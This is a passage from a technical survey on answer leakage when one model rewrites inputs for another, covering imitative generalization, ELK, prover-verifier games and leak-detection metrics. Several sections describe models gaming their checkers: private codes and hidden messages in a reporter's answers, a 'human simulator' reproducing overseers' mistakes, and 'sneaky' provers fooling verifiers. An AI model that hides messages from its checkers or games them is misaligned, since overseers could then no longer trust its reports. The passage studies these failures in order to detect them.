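| 0% | 80% | 74% | 2.7% | 8 |
| 25% | 82.5% | 80.5% | 5.0% | 6 |
| 50% | 85% | 87% | 6.9% | 4 |
| 100% | 90% | 100% | 10% | 0 |

When the reader copies the rewriter's answers, its accuracy improves but it stops being useful as a checker. Suppose instead that a clarification raises the reader's accuracy to 88 percent and leaves its errors independent. Only 1.5 percent of the answers on which the reader and rewriter agree would then be wrong, but a developer who compared rewriters by the reader's accuracy would still choose the one whose answers the reader copies. If the rewriter sees the reference answers during training, copying has an even larger advantage because it gives a perfect score.

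Copying is a realistic worry. The models in Ravikiran and Vohra's expert test gave up 41 percent of their correct answers. If the reader did the same, it would catch 4.7 of the rewriter's 10 errors instead of 8.

Independent agreement is stronger evidence when there are more possible answers, because two wrong answers are less likely to match. If each question has four options and wrong answers are spread evenly over the three incorrect ones, the error rate among answers on which the rewriter and an independent reader agree falls to 0.9 percent. The rate stays at 10 percent if the reader copies the rewriter's answer.

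The reader can also repeat the rewriter's mistakes without copying any answer. Suppose half of the rewriter's errors come from misstating the question, and the reader, which receives only the rewrite, solves the wrong problem. If the reader always gives the wrong answer in those cases, 7.7 percent of agreed answers are wrong. Showing the reader the original question as well gives it a chance to detect the misstatement.

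### Searching for background text that people can judge

In *Learning the prior* (2020), Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, proposed a likelihood objective with a human reader and a penalty for implausible text. The problem is how to predict the answers to new questions from a large set of old ones, D, when the new questions differ from the old. A neural network trained on D may generalize in ways no person would. People might generalize more sensibly, but D is too large for them to read.

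Christiano's solution is to search for a text z that contains the lessons of D, such as forecasting rules, background assumptions and numerical estimates. The search maximizes

log prior(z) + Σ log p_H(y | x, z)

The sum runs over the questions x and known answers y in D. The term p_H(y | x, z) is the probability that a person gives y when told to assume z is true, and prior(z) is how probable the person finds z. People can't judge every candidate text, so models learn to imitate their judgments. Once the search finds the best z, people use it to answer a random sample of the new questions, and a model trained to imitate their answers handles the rest.

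The sum is a likelihood reward in which the same rewrite is used for every question. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses Bayes' rule to derive the whole objective, under which the best z is the one a person would find most probable after updating on all of D.

Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano, renamed it imitative generalization. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) uses the example of sorting dog photographs by breed when every husky in the training set is standing on snow. The instruction "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" fits these photographs no better than "a husky is any picture with a white lower half". People find the first far more plausible, so the prior favors it, and it still works for huskies on grass.

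### How the prior charges for a list of answers

The text z could also list the answers, stating that photograph 1 shows a husky, photograph 2 a greyhound, and so on. A person who assumes the list is true gives every known answer a probability near 1, which brings the sum of the log probabilities close to its maximum of 0. Only the prior penalizes such a list.

Suppose there are 1,000 photographs and ten breeds, and a person who knows nothing about the breeds finds all ten equally likely for each photograph. Each entry in the list then lowers the list's log-prior by log 10, or about 2.30. Suppose also that a set of written breed descriptions has a log-prior of −100 and lets the person give the correct breed for each photograph a probability of 0.90.

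| Text z | Log-prior | Sum over the known answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −2,303 | −2,303 |
| List of all 1,000 answers | −2,303 | 0 | −2,303 |
| Descriptions of the ten breeds | −100 | −105 | −205 |

The list does no better than an empty page, because a person with consistent beliefs gives the list exactly the probability of guessing every label correctly. The penalty for stating an answer therefore cancels the gain, while a description is penalized once and helps with every photograph.

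The protection fails if people penalize labels too lightly. Someone who looks at a fluffy dog labeled "husky" may find the label 90 percent plausible without considering that nine other labels would have seemed just as plausible. With labels judged this way, the penalty for the whole list is 105, and the list scores 100 higher than the descriptions. A mixture of rules and answers can also get through. If the descriptions give the correct breed of an unusual dog a probability of 0.01, adding its label to z raises the log-likelihood by 4.61. A consistent person who believed the descriptions would penalize the label by 4.61, which cancels the gain, but someone who applied the usual penalty of 2.30 would leave a net gain for adding it.

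Christiano and Barnes both suggest asking people which of two texts is more plausible, instead of asking for a probability. Comparisons are easier to make, but they may not combine correctly across thousands of small claims.

A lenient prior is especially dangerous because the likelihood term cannot correct it. People must assume z is true when they predict the answers, so their predictions are not independent evidence about z. In the terms of the earlier calculation, they copy whatever z states, and only their judgment of z's plausibility acts as a check.

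### Problems with learning the prior

People can judge a few pages, but a text that holds everything a large network learns from D might be too long for anyone to read. Christiano originally planned to have AI systems help. In debate, for example, two models argue about what z implies and cite short passages for a person to judge. About a year later, Christiano was less optimistic about compressing a huge text in this way and wrote in a comment that z might need to look "quite a lot like the weights of a neural network".

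Barnes considers making z a network with written notes on what its parts do. This brings back the snow problem, since a note that calls the snow detector a "husky detector" is as useful on the training photographs as an accurate one. People would have to notice that the detector ignores ears, tails and fur. It is unclear whether anyone could check a large network this way.

The search may be much harder than training a network on D directly. It also relies on a model's imitation of human judgment, so it could find texts that the model rates highly but people would not. The proposal calls for continually retraining the imitating models on the current z, which should limit this problem.

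Private codes are less of a danger here than with the jointly trained pairs described earlier. When a commenter suggested that z might carry information people can't understand, Christiano replied that z is used only to help a person predict. The model that stands in for the person is trained to match human judgments, and it gets no reward for decoding z to fit the known answers.

Even with a perfect z, the last step could still fail in rare cases. Another commenter imagined a model that learns from N human answers, then answers 10N new questions and gives a disastrous answer with probability 1/(10N) each time. For large N, it has about a 90 percent chance of getting through training without a disastrous answer and a 63 percent chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that imitation guarantees only average quality and that rare failures need a separate solution.

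*Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes Barnes saying on a podcast that the researchers had nothing in mind that "actually seems like it would work". Barnes still considered the approach the right sort of direction. It is best read as a description of what a penalty for leaked answers would have to measure.

### Text that agrees with the checker's mistakes

Independence can also fail in the opposite direction, when the strong model learns to give answers that match what the checker already believes. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, studies this with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show, and a second component, called the reporter, uses the system's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers train the reporter on cases where people are confident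 of the answer.

Two different reporters can get a perfect score on those cases. The "direct translator" reports what the system has inferred about the diamond, while the "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the simulator answers that it is safe. If the training answers contain even one human mistake, the simulator scores higher because it reproduces the mistake.

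In the earlier example, a rewriter of this kind would agree with the reader on every question and be wrong on 20 percent of them, twice the error rate of the original rewriter. A likelihood reward has the same weakness if the reference answers come from the people who are supposed to check the rewriter.

The report also considers imitative generalization as a solution, but objects that the z that best predicts the video may not use familiar concepts such as "diamond" or "robber". People could then use z to predict every frame and still not know whether the diamond was there. A footnote adds that z might instead keep the familiar words but change their meaning, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

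### Answers that carry a second message

Hidden encodings became a central objection a few months later, when the Alignment Research Center reviewed 197 entries to a prize contest. Its *ELK prize results* (2022) discusses a popular proposal to add another AI system that reads the reporter's answers and uses them for a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. The reporter earns a reward when its answers help. The hope was that a direct translator, which conveys what is really happening, would help more than a human simulator.

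The objection is that a reporter can help the other system without informing the person. It can vary the phrasing and syntax of an answer while keeping its meaning, or give arbitrary answers to questions that people cannot settle. Ten yes-or-no details that the checker cannot verify can encode any of 1,024 messages, which the other system could read if it had learned the code.

Contestants suggested removing variation in wording, allowing only a few possible answers and penalizing answers that contradict one another. These measures make a code harder to use, but the center describes a version that can still work. The reporter picks one of the complete, consistent stories the person would find possible, and its choice carries the message. For example, it could encode the message in a claim about the dark side of the moon, which nothing else in the story contradicts. Developers can exclude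 irrelevant questions like that one, but if tampering is possible, the visible evidence also leaves open whether it happened.

The center gave its main prizes to proposals that only this harder objection could defeat, because the objection also assumes that a reporter could find and use such a code with reasonable computing effort. The objection is theoretical, and the contest did not test it on trained models.

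### Training a model to be checkable

Prover-verifier games train the checker on wrong answers as well as correct ones. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI first found that rewarding a strong model only for correct answers to grade-school math problems could make its solutions harder to check. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging these solutions as they did with less optimized ones.

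They instead train a small verifier, which corresponds to the reader, to predict whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover earns one for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. They repeat this training over several rounds, so the verifier keeps learning from the latest attempts to fool it.

The sneaky prover makes copying the stated answer unreliable. If half of the solutions are wrong, a verifier that accepts every stated answer will be correct only half the time. With an ordinary likelihood reward, however, a rewriter that is shown the correct answer can always state it, so joint training never penalizes the reader for believing it.

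Over the rounds, the small verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate, though not as accurate as a model trained only for correctness. The training did not give people the same protection against a model that was trying to mislead them. They got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. Since the helpful prover aims for correct solutions and the sneaky one for wrong ones, people may have accepted more of both.

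*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2025) extends the game to several rounds and more than one prover, which gives the verifier more ways to probe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes why two provers that cannot communicate are attractive in theory. Neither knows what the verifier has asked the other, so they have to keep a false story consistent without coordinating their answers. Two copies of one model may still make the same mistake, and their agreement would then be little better evidence than a single answer.

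## How to detect leakage

A developer can look for leakage in the rewrite itself. They can also change the reader, the question, or the answer given to the rewriter, and measure how the output changes.

### Searching the text for the answer

The simplest test is to search the rewrite for y. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), which studies how well one model can use another's reasoning, searches for the answer to each AIME problem as a standalone number. AIME answers are integers, so this search finds any answer written in digits, but it also gives a false positive when an intermediate result happens to equal the answer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a narrower rule for mathematics, which requires a phrase such as "the answer should be" or the box that models put around a final answer. The box accounted for 46.8 percent of the matches. This rule misses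 rewrites that mention the number without presenting it as the answer.

Neither rule catches a paraphrase, so researchers often use a language model as a judge. *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, whose rule for hints appeared earlier, also instructs its judge not to solve the problem. A judge that solved it could flag any good clarification, because the answer follows from the clarification. But under this instruction, a hint can give nearly all of the solution and still pass.

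Partial solutions need a separate check. *Reasoning that Travels* includes one for ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles whose answer is a grid. One judge looks for the complete solution in a single statement. Another records which cells of the grid first become correct in each segment of the text, so a developer can see how much of the answer has been revealed by any point. This method only works when the answer can be divided into parts.

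Judges make mistakes too, and few studies measure how many. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* does, by checking its detectors against 205 hand-labeled candidate sentences.

When a text has to contain the answer, as an AI teacher's explanation of a solved problem does, a developer can measure how early the answer appears. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* recommends the share of answer-first texts as a warning sign because developers can measure it before training a student on the texts. The share is informative only when compared with the share among texts written by a model that hasn't seen the answer, since many of those also state the answer early.

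### The perplexity ratio

The leak penalty of Zhou and colleagues compares how predictable y is before and after rewriting. A judge model J, which takes no part in solving the problem, computes the perplexity of y given each text:

ratio = PPL_J(y | x) / ( PPL_J(y | z) + ε )

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The training program flags a rewrite as a leak if the ratio exceeds a threshold, which Zhou and colleagues set at 5.

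Suppose the original question is "36 crates arrived with 47 bottles in each. What's the total?" The perplexities below are invented.

| Text the judge receives | Perplexity of "1,692" | Ratio | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original question | 40 | 1 | No |
| "What is 47 × 36?" | 20 | 2 | No |
| "What is 47 × 30 plus 47 × 6?" | 10 | 4 | No |
| "What is 1,410 + 282?" | 4 | 10 | Yes |
| "The total is 1,692" | 1.05 | 38 | Yes |

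The two partial solutions fall between the clarification and the stated answer, one above the threshold and one below it. Where they fall depends on how well the judge multiplies and adds, not on how much of the reader's work the rewriter has done.

The ratio catches paraphrases that a string search misses. Zhou and colleagues tested it on a problem about the number of real roots of an equation, whose answer is 7. The judge's perplexity was 35.81 with the original question. The paraphrase "The answer equals 2³ − 1" gave a ratio of 17.5, and "It can be shown that the answer is seven" gave 32.6.

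But a good clarification can also push the ratio far above 5. In the earlier Roman numeral example, rewriting "XLVII + XXXVI" as "47 + 36" raised the probability of 83 from 0.05 to 0.80. For a judge with the same abilities as that reader, the perplexity would fall from 20 to 1.25, a ratio of 16. Stating the answer would give a ratio of 19.8. These ratios are so close that, with even a little variation between questions, no threshold could reliably separate clarifications from leaked answers.

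The ratio also cannot exceed the original perplexity, because perplexity is never below 1. Zhou and colleagues present "What is 1+1?" as a case where the method avoids a false alarm, since a harmless rewording lowered the perplexity only from 1.26 to 1.08. But with an original perplexity that low, the method could not have flagged "The answer is 2" either. Even a hard multiple-choice question has this problem. If the judge spreads its probability evenly over four option letters, the perplexity is 4, so no rewrite can reach a threshold of 5.

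Leaks are also harder to detect in long answers, because perplexity averages over tokens. Suppose y has 20 tokens and a rewrite reveals the one number that matters, raising that token's probability from 0.01 to nearly 1. If the other tokens' probabilities stay the same, the perplexity ratio is only 1.26.

Zhou and colleagues measured the test's accuracy on a mix of legitimate rewrites of MATH problems and rewrites with an answer deliberately inserted. With a threshold of 4, 96.7 percent of the flagged rewrites were leaks, and the test found 87.3 percent of all leaks. It found 86.8 percent at a threshold of 5 and only 50.2 percent at 10.

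These figures are better than they would be in ordinary use, where leaks may be rare. If the benchmark contained equal numbers of leaks and legitimate rewrites, a threshold of 4 wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the legitimate ones. At that rate, if one rewrite in 100 were a leak, fewer than a quarter of the flagged rewrites would be leaks. The benchmark's leaks were also inserted, not produced by training against the penalty, and such training rewards a rewriter for finding leaks that stay below the threshold.

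The perplexity ratio doesn't reveal a private code that the judge can't decode, because the perplexity stays at 40 and the ratio stays at 1. Using the reader as the judge would reveal any code the reader responds to. But the logarithm of the ratio is then the per-token gain in likelihood, which is also high for useful clarifications.

### A reader that has not learned the code

To detect a private code, a developer needs a reader that cannot have learned it. Training a new reader on the selector's outputs does not help, because the training data pairs the same selections with the same labels. If the selector picks a full stop for every positive review, the new reader learns that rule just as the old one did. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (Qin, Amariucai and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem in an image selector called VIBI. A retrained reader predicted the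 label with 72 percent accuracy from a single pixel in an irrelevant part of the image.

Jethani and colleagues solve this with EVAL-X, a reader that trains on random parts of the input. For every training example, the program flips a coin for each feature to decide whether to show it. EVAL-X, written q, then maximizes the average of

log q(y | x_R)

where x_R contains the features the coin flips happened to reveal. Because chance alone determines R, which features are visible reveals nothing about y. EVAL-X can only learn from their values. With enough data and a good enough model, it learns the true probability of each label given any subset of the features.

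The developer then gives EVAL-X the selector's choices and compares EVAL-X's accuracy with that of the selector's own reader. If EVAL-X is much less accurate, this suggests that the selector is encoding the answer in its choices. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell sharply for L2X, which used a one-pixel code, and from 93.1 to 50.3 percent for INVASE. It fell only from 93.8 to 86.7 percent for REAL-X, a selector whose own reader also learns from random subsets.

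The test is much less sensitive when a code carries only part of the answer. Jethani and colleagues also used artificial datasets with a switch feature like those described earlier. In one, L2X selected the switch feature in only 24.3 percent of cases, although it mattered in all of them. L2X's own reader was 67.1 percent accurate and EVAL-X was 68.4 percent accurate on the same selections, so a developer looking for a drop in accuracy would have missed the problem.

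EVAL-X may raise false alarms because it may predict poorly from unusual selections. In training, the coin flips leave about 392 of an image's 784 pixels visible, and almost always between 350 and 434. EVAL-X therefore gets practically no training on images with a single visible pixel, which could cause some of its errors on them. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate models trained on each subset of features and found similar results, but they acknowledge that ideal training may be difficult in practice. Qin and colleagues consider this a particular concern when the input has many features.

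### Real evidence chosen to favor one answer

A selector can also leak the label without a code, by showing only the evidence that supports it. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) gives the example of a hospital discharge note that includes the phrase "denies chest pain". Based on the full note, the patient has a 55 percent chance of readmission. If the patient was readmitted, a selector with access to that label can leave out "denies", and the chance then appears to be 80 percent.

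Suppose that for patients who were not readmitted, the selector hides different words and makes that outcome look 70 percent likely. For 100 patients with such notes, 55 of whom return, the average log-probability of the true outcome is

full note: 0.55 × log 0.55 + 0.45 × log 0.45 = −0.69

selected words: 0.55 × log 0.80 + 0.45 × log 0.70 = −0.28

The shortened notes appear to predict the outcome better than the complete ones, although they contain less. EVAL-X would not flag this, because every visible word is real evidence and nothing in its input shows that the selector chose which words to hide.

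*Don't be fooled* proves that explanations made with knowledge of the label can have this effect. It also proves that, on average, a selector without access to the label cannot beat the full input when the evaluator knows the true probabilities. Under those conditions, a score above that of the full input is proof of leakage. With a real reader, such a score isn't proof, because a clarification can also make the input easier to use.

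A milder version affects answer-blind selectors that first predict a label and then look for words to support it. They can't beat the full input on average, but they can make their own guess look too certain. In another example from Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, a model estimates a patient's risk of death at 52 percent and highlights the parts of the notes that support this prediction. A clinician who reads only the highlights could miss the evidence against the prediction, which is a serious flaw when the reader's job is to check it.

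One-sided selection may help explain why EVAL-X is easy to game. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes two simple methods that encode the label and still get the best possible EVAL-X scores. An independent reader learns which words go with which label. A selector that has inferred the label can then select a word that goes with it, whether or not that word explains anything about the text.

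### Scores for written explanations

Researchers have tried to measure how much an explanation in ordinary language helps after allowing for leakage. Hase and colleagues' method, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), builds on their earlier test. That test counts an explanation as leaking if a reader model can use it to predict the explaining model's answer, correct or not, without seeing the question.

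Each explanation's gain is 1 if it turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise, compared with a reader that sees only the question. The score is

LAS = ½ × (average gain of leaking explanations + average gain of non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak the answer. The reader predicts 54 of those 90 answers correctly from the question alone and all 90 with the explanations, a gain of 0.40. For the 10 non-leaking explanations, it goes from 6 correct to 5, a gain of −0.10. The overall gain is 0.35, but LAS is 0.15 because it averages the two groups' gains with equal weight. Half of the score therefore depends on only ten explanations, and the other half still counts the full gain from leaks.

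To check the leak indicator, three of the researchers took the reader model's place on 600 examples and tried to guess the answer from the explanation alone. Of the explanations the model had marked as leaking, 88 percent also gave the answer away to the researchers. The model missed 20 percent of those the researchers found to leak. Some false alarms are unavoidable because a lucky guess also counts as a leak. With three labels, random guessing would mark a third of empty explanations as leaking.

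Human ratings of explanations can't replace a test for leakage. Hase and colleagues collected 902 ratings on a five-point scale, and explanations that gave away the answer scored slightly higher than the others. On common-sense questions, they averaged 2.58, compared with 2.44 for the rest. Leakage predicted the ratings better than anything else the researchers measured.

*REV* replaces accuracy with probabilities and compares each explanation with an empty one, b, that merely combines the question and the answer in a sentence:

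REV = log g(y | z, b) − log g′(y | b)

Both g and g′ are trained reader models. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh, b is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator". An explanation that adds nothing to this sentence should score about zero, while one that gives the reason refrigeration works can score higher. An informative argument for a wrong answer also gets a positive score, so the measure has to be read alongside accuracy.

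RORA, the method of Jiang and colleagues, tries to make the reader ignore the leaking words:

1. A small model learns to predict the label from the explanation alone. The words that influence it most, averaged over the whole dataset, are the suspected leaks.
2. Another model rewrites those words once for each possible label and leaves the rest of the text alone. "The answer is True" then also appears as "The answer is False", while the correct label stays the same.
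3. A reader trains on all the versions, with a penalty that pushes it to use only features that work equally well in every version.

The score is this reader's log-probability of y given the question and the explanation, minus that of a reader given only the question:

RORA = log p_invariant(y | x, z) − log p_baseline(y | x)

Jiang and colleagues compared the measures on the earlier yes-or-no questions, such as the one about Chuck Norris. A good measure should give the first two rows of the table similar scores and rank them above the last two. The measures use different scales, so scores can only be compared within a column.

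| Explanation | Gain in log-probability, no adjustment | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.121 | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Written by people, plus "The answer is True" (or False) | 0.673 | Undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer combined | 0.505 | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| "The answer is True" (or False) | 0.673 | Undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

Only RORA gives the right order. LAS is undefined in two rows because every explanation in them leaks, which leaves no non-leaking group to average. REV scores the bare answer highest, probably because "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" still leaves its reader slightly unsure whether the label is "True", and the bare answer removes that doubt. REV does much better on multiple-choice common-sense questions, scoring human explanations at 0.284 and the bare answer at −0.010. LAS is defined for all the explanations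 there, but it ranks the bare answer first.

RORA depends on the small model finding every leak without learning to reason. For the yes-or-no questions, Jiang and colleagues used FastText, a simple classifier that largely ignores word order, so it would probably miss a code based on the order of sentences. RORA would also still credit a partial solution if no single word in it predicts the label across the dataset. Too strong a penalty removes credit from good explanations as well, and their scores fell toward zero when the penalty's weight rose above 100. Across individual examples, RORA's scores had a correlation of 0.36 with human judgments of new information, which is modest but far better than REV's 0.05.

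*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) scores reasoning by how much its beginning helps another model, but removes the credit if a leak detector finds the answer in that part. Reasoning still gets credit for any leak the detector misses.

### Giving the rewriter a wrong answer

An answer-shown rewriter allows a more direct experiment. The developer replaces y in its input with a wrong answer, y′, and lets it write a new text, z′. If the rewriter passes on whatever answer it receives, the reader should now move toward y′:

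pull = log p(y′ | x, z′) − log p(y′ | x, z)

Suppose the correct option is B. The reader gives option C a probability of 0.05 when the rewrite was made for B and 0.70 when it was made for C. The pull is 2.64, so the rewriter's choice of answer largely determines the reader's.

Unlike planting a wrong answer in a finished rewrite, this test doesn't require the developer to know where the answer is. The rewriter encodes the answer itself, so the test can reveal a private code, provided the developer uses the reader that can decode it. The test also detects partial solutions if the rewriter adjusts its intermediate results to fit y′. One type of model studied by Hase and colleagues already writes a separate explanation for every answer option, and these explanations could be used for such a test.

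Ambiguous questions cause false alarms. If a rewriter is told that the answer to "What is half of 12 plus 8?" is 10 instead of 14, it can legitimately reword the question to fit the other reading, and the reader will then answer 10. The developer should therefore use questions with only one reasonable interpretation. The test can also miss a leak if the rewriter detects that y′ is wrong and passes on its own solution instead, which is most likely when the question is easy. The test doesn't apply to an answer-blind rewriter, because there is no answer to replace.

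### Deleting the answer

The deletion test removes the answer from the rewrite and runs the reader again, as the DeepRetrieval researchers did with search queries. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2026) adds a control that instead removes a random stretch of the same length, so the developer can separate the effect of losing the answer from the effect of damaging the text.

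They tested models that rewrite retrieved documents for questions requiring several facts. In about 80 percent of cases, the rewrite contained the correct answer word for word. The table gives F1 scores for one reader, Qwen2.5-7B, on those cases.

| Text the reader received | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 23.93 | 17.52 |
| Rewrite | 54.38 | 62.15 |
| Rewrite with a random stretch masked | 50.64 | 60.22 |
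| Rewrite with the answer masked | 19.95 | 21.63 |
| Rewrite with the answer replaced by "the answer was removed" | 17.25 | 11.16 |
| Rewrite with the answer replaced by "thing" | 14.86 | 9.71 |

Across 12 combinations of readers, rewriters and datasets, deleting the answer lowered scores by 28 to 64 points more than deleting a random stretch of text. Li and colleagues conclude that further proof is needed before crediting most of the rewriters' benefit to better organization of the evidence.

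The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. These questions mostly ask for a name or phrase from the documents, so a reader needs to see that phrase whether the documents are original or rewritten. Li and colleagues did not test deleting the answer from the original documents, which would probably also have lowered the score sharply. The reader did poorly with the original documents even though they contained all the necessary evidence, so having the answer somewhere in the text was not enough. The rewriter either removed distractions or worked out which phrase was the answer, and deleting the answer doesn't show which it did.

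The results in the table also depend on the replacement text. With a standard mask marker, the edited 2WikiMultihopQA rewrites still beat the original documents by 4.12 points, which a developer might attribute to better organization. With four other replacements, the rewrites scored 3.33 to 7.81 points lower than the documents. The mask marker may have shown the reader where to fill in a blank.

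Li and colleagues also inserted the answer into rewrites that lacked it. Adding it in a note at the beginning raised F1 by 0.7 to 9.7 points in 10 of the 12 combinations, but adding it in the middle usually lowered F1. A reader model can therefore fail to use a stated answer that doesn't fit the surrounding text, so an insertion that doesn't raise the score is only weak evidence that a more natural leak wouldn't.

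Deleting the answer string misses paraphrases, partial solutions and codes. The results are also unreliable if the reader can recognize edited text. Hsia and colleagues wrapped a film-review classifier in a program that detected when the words in the classifier's explanation were missing and then changed the prediction. This raised the classifier's score on a deletion test from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing its predictions or explanations for complete reviews. They designed the program to game the test, but a reader trained jointly with the rewriter could also become unusually sensitive to missing words.

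### Other readers and new questions

Giving the rewrites to a different model tests for private codes. Zhou and colleagues trained one version of their rewriter with only the smallest reader, Qwen3-0.6B, and then used it with Qwen2.5-72B, whose accuracy rose by an average of 3.9 points across three mathematics tests. A code developed for a tiny model would be unlikely to help one 120 times its size, so most of the improvement probably came from the ordinary meaning of the text. The result doesn't rule out leakage through solved steps or stated answers.

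A second reader that is closely related to the first may understand the same code, and a reader that needs no clarification may cause a false alarm. Developers can reduce both risks by using several unrelated models with similar unaided accuracy.

To test whether a rewriter relies on memorized answers, a developer can compare its benefit on training questions with its benefit on questions written after training, or on old questions with changed numbers. GSM-Symbolic, for example, consists of grade-school math problems with new names and numbers. Zhou and colleagues' rewriter raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on it from 50.8 to 66.1 percent, so memorized answers cannot explain most of that gain. But a leaking rewriter that can solve new problems will leak their answers too, so a similar benefit on new questions does not prove that the rewriter only clarifies them. The benefit can also shrink without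 memorization if the new questions are harder or leave less room for improvement.

Manual inspection is useful when leaks should be obvious. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* reports a manual check of 100 randomly chosen hints, read alongside the questions and options, which found none that revealed the answer. With a sample of that size, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 3 percent.

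### Which test finds which leak

In the table, a "recalled answer" is one the rewriter memorized during training and includes explicitly in its output. Most tests can detect that the answer is there but not where it came from.

| Test | Open statement | Partial solution | Recalled answer | Private code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String search | Yes, if the wording matches | No | Yes, if the wording matches | No |
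| Language model as judge | Yes | Only with a separate check | Yes | No |
| Perplexity ratio | Yes, unless y was already likely or is long | Depends on the threshold | Same as for an open statement | Only if the judge knows the code |
| EVAL-X or a different reader | No | No | No | Often |
| Hiding the question, as in LAS | Yes | If the result points to the answer by itself | Yes | Only with a reader that knows the code |
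| REV | Unreliable for yes-or-no questions | No | Unreliable for yes-or-no questions | No |
| RORA | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Only simple codes |
| Wrong answer given to the rewriter | Yes, if it was shown the answer | Often, if it was shown the answer | No | Yes, with the original reader |
| Deleting the answer | Yes, if the wording matches | No | Yes, if the wording matches | No |
| New questions | Only if the rewriter can't solve them | Only if the rewriter can't solve them | Yes | Only if the rewriter can't solve them |

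## How to prevent leakage

Training favors leaks when all five premises set out earlier hold, so a remedy has to make at least one of them false. Most remedies do so only for some kinds of leakage.

### Limiting what the rewriter knows

The simplest remedy is to withhold the answer y from the rewriter's prompt, so that the rewriter cannot copy it. This does little harm when the rewriter can do the task itself, but a lot when it cannot, as with Sakana's teachers. The rewriter can still leak the answer by solving the problem or remembering the answer.

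A stricter approach limits what the rewriter knows about the input. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, prove that a selector's choices carry no hidden information exactly when

p(selection | selected values) = p(selection | all values, y)

The selector's choice of what to show must not depend on anything it hides. In one example that breaks this rule, y is the sum of two independent features.

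| First feature | Second feature | y | What the reader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | The first feature is 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | The second feature is 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | The second feature is 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

The selector shows only three of the eight values, but the reader can still get every label right because each message occurs for only one input.

SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion) makes it impossible for a selector's choices to leak hidden values, because the selector never reads a value that stays hidden. It picks the first feature without seeing any of the input, then uses that feature's value to decide whether to stop or which feature to reveal next. It can never hide a feature again after revealing it. The same rule prevents one-sided selection. To hide the word "denies" in "denies chest pain" because of its meaning, the selector would have to read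 the word first, and it would then have to leave it visible.

Oosterhuis and colleagues tested this on a problem with ten binary features, small enough that they could calculate the best possible accuracy without leakage for any number of selected features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and another selector, TabNet, all beat that limit, which proves that they leaked. TabNet predicted perfectly from two features, although the label depends on all ten. SUWR stayed within the limit. On six larger artificial datasets with separate test data, SUWR predicted at least as well as the other four. The researchers suggest that leakage gives a selector more ways to overfit.

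SUWR has two drawbacks. Its first choice has to follow the same rule for every input, and each step needs another call to the model. It would suit a retriever that opens documents one at a time and passes every document it opens to the downstream model, but not a question rewriter, which has to read the whole question before it can reword it.

### Limiting what the rewriter can send

A length cap is a poor defense when the answer y is short. In the problem about crates of bottles, for example, the answer "1,692" fits under a cap that would cut off most clarifications. Caps are more useful when y is long.

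Developers can also restrict the rewriter to copying sentences from the source. This stops it from adding an answer that isn't in the source, but its choice of sentences can still signal the answer. There are 190 ways to choose two sentences out of 20, which is enough to encode about 7.6 bits, and a yes-or-no answer needs only one.

Jethani and colleagues proved that asking for fewer words can make the selector more likely to encode the answer in its choice of words. A sparsity penalty penalizes every word the selector shows, but not the information carried by which word it picks. A length limit or sparsity penalty is therefore safest with a reader that cannot learn the code.

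### Keeping the reader from learning a code

Freezing the reader stops it from adapting to the rewriter, but also prevents useful adaptation, such as that of the second model in the translation experiment. Training the rewriter with several unrelated readers also helps, because a code that works for one reader brings no reward from the others. Neither measure stops the rewriter from stating the answer in plain words, which every reader can use.

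Sometimes the reader has to be trained, for example because no existing model can predict from a few scattered pixels. For their selector REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues train the reader only on random selections, as they do with EVAL-X, so it cannot learn to infer y from which parts of the input the selector chooses. The selector learns from the probabilities this reader assigns to y. Training the two in alternation gives similar results to training the reader first.

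Radiologists gave REAL-X's chest X-ray selections the best average rank, 1.08, compared with 2.29 for the next method. But REAL-X selects more irrelevant features than INVASE. On three artificial datasets, they made up 2.6 to 10.7 percent of REAL-X's selections and 1.1 to 3.1 percent of INVASE's.

REAL-X still exceeded the no-leakage limit in the test by Oosterhuis and colleagues. One-sided selection is the likely cause, because REAL-X's reader cannot have learned a code.

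### Adding an opponent

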